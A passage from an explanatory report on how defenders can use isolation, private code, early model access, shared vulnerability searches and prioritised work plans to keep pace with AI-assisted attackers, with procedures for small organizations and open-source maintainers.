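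Isolation limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found. Narrower permissions, for example, could have contained the intruders at Hugging Face. Isolation takes more staff time than compute, and it fails if the barrier itself has a flaw. Firecracker keeps virtual machines apart, but the dashboard lists a flaw in it that could let a virtual machine write outside its bounds on the host computer. Another flaw, in the container tool runc, let a malicious container image write to the host's files. These tools are good candidates for a shared search for flaws because many organizations use them.

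### Code the attacker cannot see

Private source code gives the defender's model information that the attacker's doesn't have. The advantage is largest for software that runs only on the defender's own servers. The attacker can't use a thousand machines to search its own copy for flaws, and has to test its guesses over the network, where they may set off alarms. The defender also knows the system and can tell its model which accounts and data matter most.

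Owners can also repair their own code faster. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that customers used Anthropic's Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

Keeping source code secret protects software much less when customers can download the program, since models have found flaws in compiled Windows code. Private programs also contain public libraries, and intruders can steal the rest of the code. The agents that broke into Hugging Face reached source code.

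### Early access

A head start lets defenders search for flaws before attackers have an equally good model. The largest so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026, giving about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview. These first partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on June 2. The Hacker News reports at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities by July, based on a survey of only some partners.

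GLM-5.3's weights became public on August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*. By then, Glasswing's first partners had had a model of roughly similar or greater ability for 143 days. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, so its selected partners had 14 days with it before the public release. The table applies the earlier head-start formula to both periods, with r = 10.

| Average time the defender needs to find the flaw | Attacker finds it first, no head start | After 14 days | After 143 days |
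| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 91% | 57% | 0.8% |
| 1 year | 91% | 87% | 61% |

Two weeks is too short to find hard flaws and leaves little time for repairs. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, so a partner that found one on Z.ai's first day might have finished the patch just as the weights came out.

Slow repairs also limited the benefit of Glasswing's longer head start. By May 22, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Anthropic noted that many of the reports were recent and that its count might be missing some patches, but it admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic hadn't released enough detail for others to check its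 claims.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It reports that the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings between September 8 and November 2, but only 15 more were marked as fixed. The curl project had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a related Anthropic scanning service. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws could have been of little use to attackers, or repairs could have come in time.

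Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes its own software, the fix doesn't appear in the ledger. The head start has probably helped companies with their own engineers much more than volunteer projects.

Most small organizations never receive early access and benefit only when they install their suppliers' updates. Vetted defenders can apply for Claude models with fewer safeguards, but in a test that The Hacker News describes, the basic defensive access level still blocked 46 of 50 tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. The level for authorized attack testing blocked none. A defender that wants to test whether a flaw is exploitable may still need an open model.

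### Sharing the search and the repairs

Pooling works well against a richer attacker because everyone who runs the same library can use the same fix. In the earlier example, 20 organizations cut r from 10 to 0.5 by sharing a search. On the logarithmic curve above, the number of flaws that only the attacker has found then falls from 35 to about 6.

If all 20 report separately, though, they could overwhelm the maintainers. Each finds 50 flaws, so the project receives 1,000 reports of only about 93 distinct flaws. Reading them all at four hours each would take 4,000 hours, compared with about 370 if someone merged the duplicates first. A post on the Openwall (2026) mailing list quotes a similar warning that a popular library may receive five descriptions of one flaw in a week.

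Several groups are now trying to do this merging. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites in June, with a shared response team and a single process for reporting and fixing flaws. Its founders include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Akrites was due to start taking reports in September (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). A separate coalition, Athena, had already processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

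Others send finished fixes. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's experts checked the models' findings and submitted 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week. *IBM and Red Hat Fix 400+ Security Vulnerabilities* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the two companies fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in common Java libraries.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security. The grants can be used for patching, automating scans and repairs, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack (TNW, 2026). The credits cover tokens but don't pay for maintainers' time. CNCF suggests that companies also pay for professional triage and give expert employees time to work on fixes.

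Sharing also has weaknesses. Akrites takes over a package only if it has no active maintainer, so it leaves out packages whose maintainers are active but overwhelmed. Athena plans to rebuild projects as hardened versions before flaws are publicly disclosed, which could reveal the flaws early. That happened with the PHP repair from Chainguard, the company that leads Athena. JPMorganChase's security chief wants Akrites to measure success by installed patches rather than published ones.

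### An order of work for a small organization

This procedure is for an organization that mostly runs other people's software, such as a small hospital or a local government. It starts with measures that work regardless of the attacker's budget.

1. List every machine and service that the internet can reach, including those that suppliers manage. Shut down what nobody needs and put the rest behind a secure login where possible.
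2. Turn on automatic updates for browsers and public-facing systems. Disconnect or isolate any device that no longer gets updates.
3. Require a second login factor, remove unnecessary administrator rights, and limit what suppliers' software can do. Separate the systems that the organization can't operate without.
4. Keep logs from individual computers, and pay for someone to respond at night and on weekends, through a shared service if necessary. Arrange access to an open model and test it on real attack data before an emergency.
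5. Run the shared model against the organization's own settings and any software it wrote itself. Fix what it finds before paying for another search.
6. Put any remaining money or staff time into a joint effort on the libraries that the organization depends on.

An organization that writes no software can spend almost nothing on searching code. One that runs a large custom website should move step 5 ahead of any expensive monitoring.

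Several signs suggest that the budget is badly divided. If the model keeps finding missing updates and old passwords, the organization should pay for upkeep before buying more tokens. If important alerts go unanswered over the weekend, it needs people on call more than a better model. If practice intrusions reach critical systems before anyone can respond, it should isolate those systems better. If updates and responses are fast but attackers keep getting in through the organization's own code, it has probably spent too little on searching.

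### An order of work for a maintainer

A maintainer of widely used software faces attackers with more reason to search, but also has more potential allies.

1. Measure how many flaws the project can repair each week, including review and release. Limit the number of reports under full evaluation to what that capacity can handle, and use a model to merge and rank the rest.
2. Remove old features, or turn them off by default, starting with those that read untrusted input. Warn users first, because some may depend on them.
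3. Build tests for normal behavior and for every past flaw. Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender will eventually close every hole in a fixed, finite set, but only if each remaining hole always has some chance of discovery, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them.
4. Search new code before release. Search the most exposed old code again whenever a stronger open model comes out, and use early access if someone offers it.
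5. Ask large users and groups such as Akrites for tested patches and review time along with their reports. Keep fixes private until release, then get them to users quickly.
6. Use any longer-term grant to replace the parts that keep producing the same kind of flaw.

The equal-delay rule can help balance steps 1 and 4. The maintainer can check the version history for how long recent flaws went unnoticed and compare that with how long their repairs took. This comparison should exclude very old flaws, because they went unnoticed mostly during the years before models could search well.

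| Sign | What to change |
| --- | --- |
| Reports wait longer each month | Move time and tokens from searching to triage and repair |
| The queue is short, but outsiders keep finding flaws that the project's own search missed | Search more, or try a stronger model or another harness |
| Attackers get around published patches | Spend more on tests, variants and review |
| Patches are ready, but most users run old versions | Work on release schedules and automatic updates |
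| The same kind of flaw keeps returning | Redesign or remove that part of the code |
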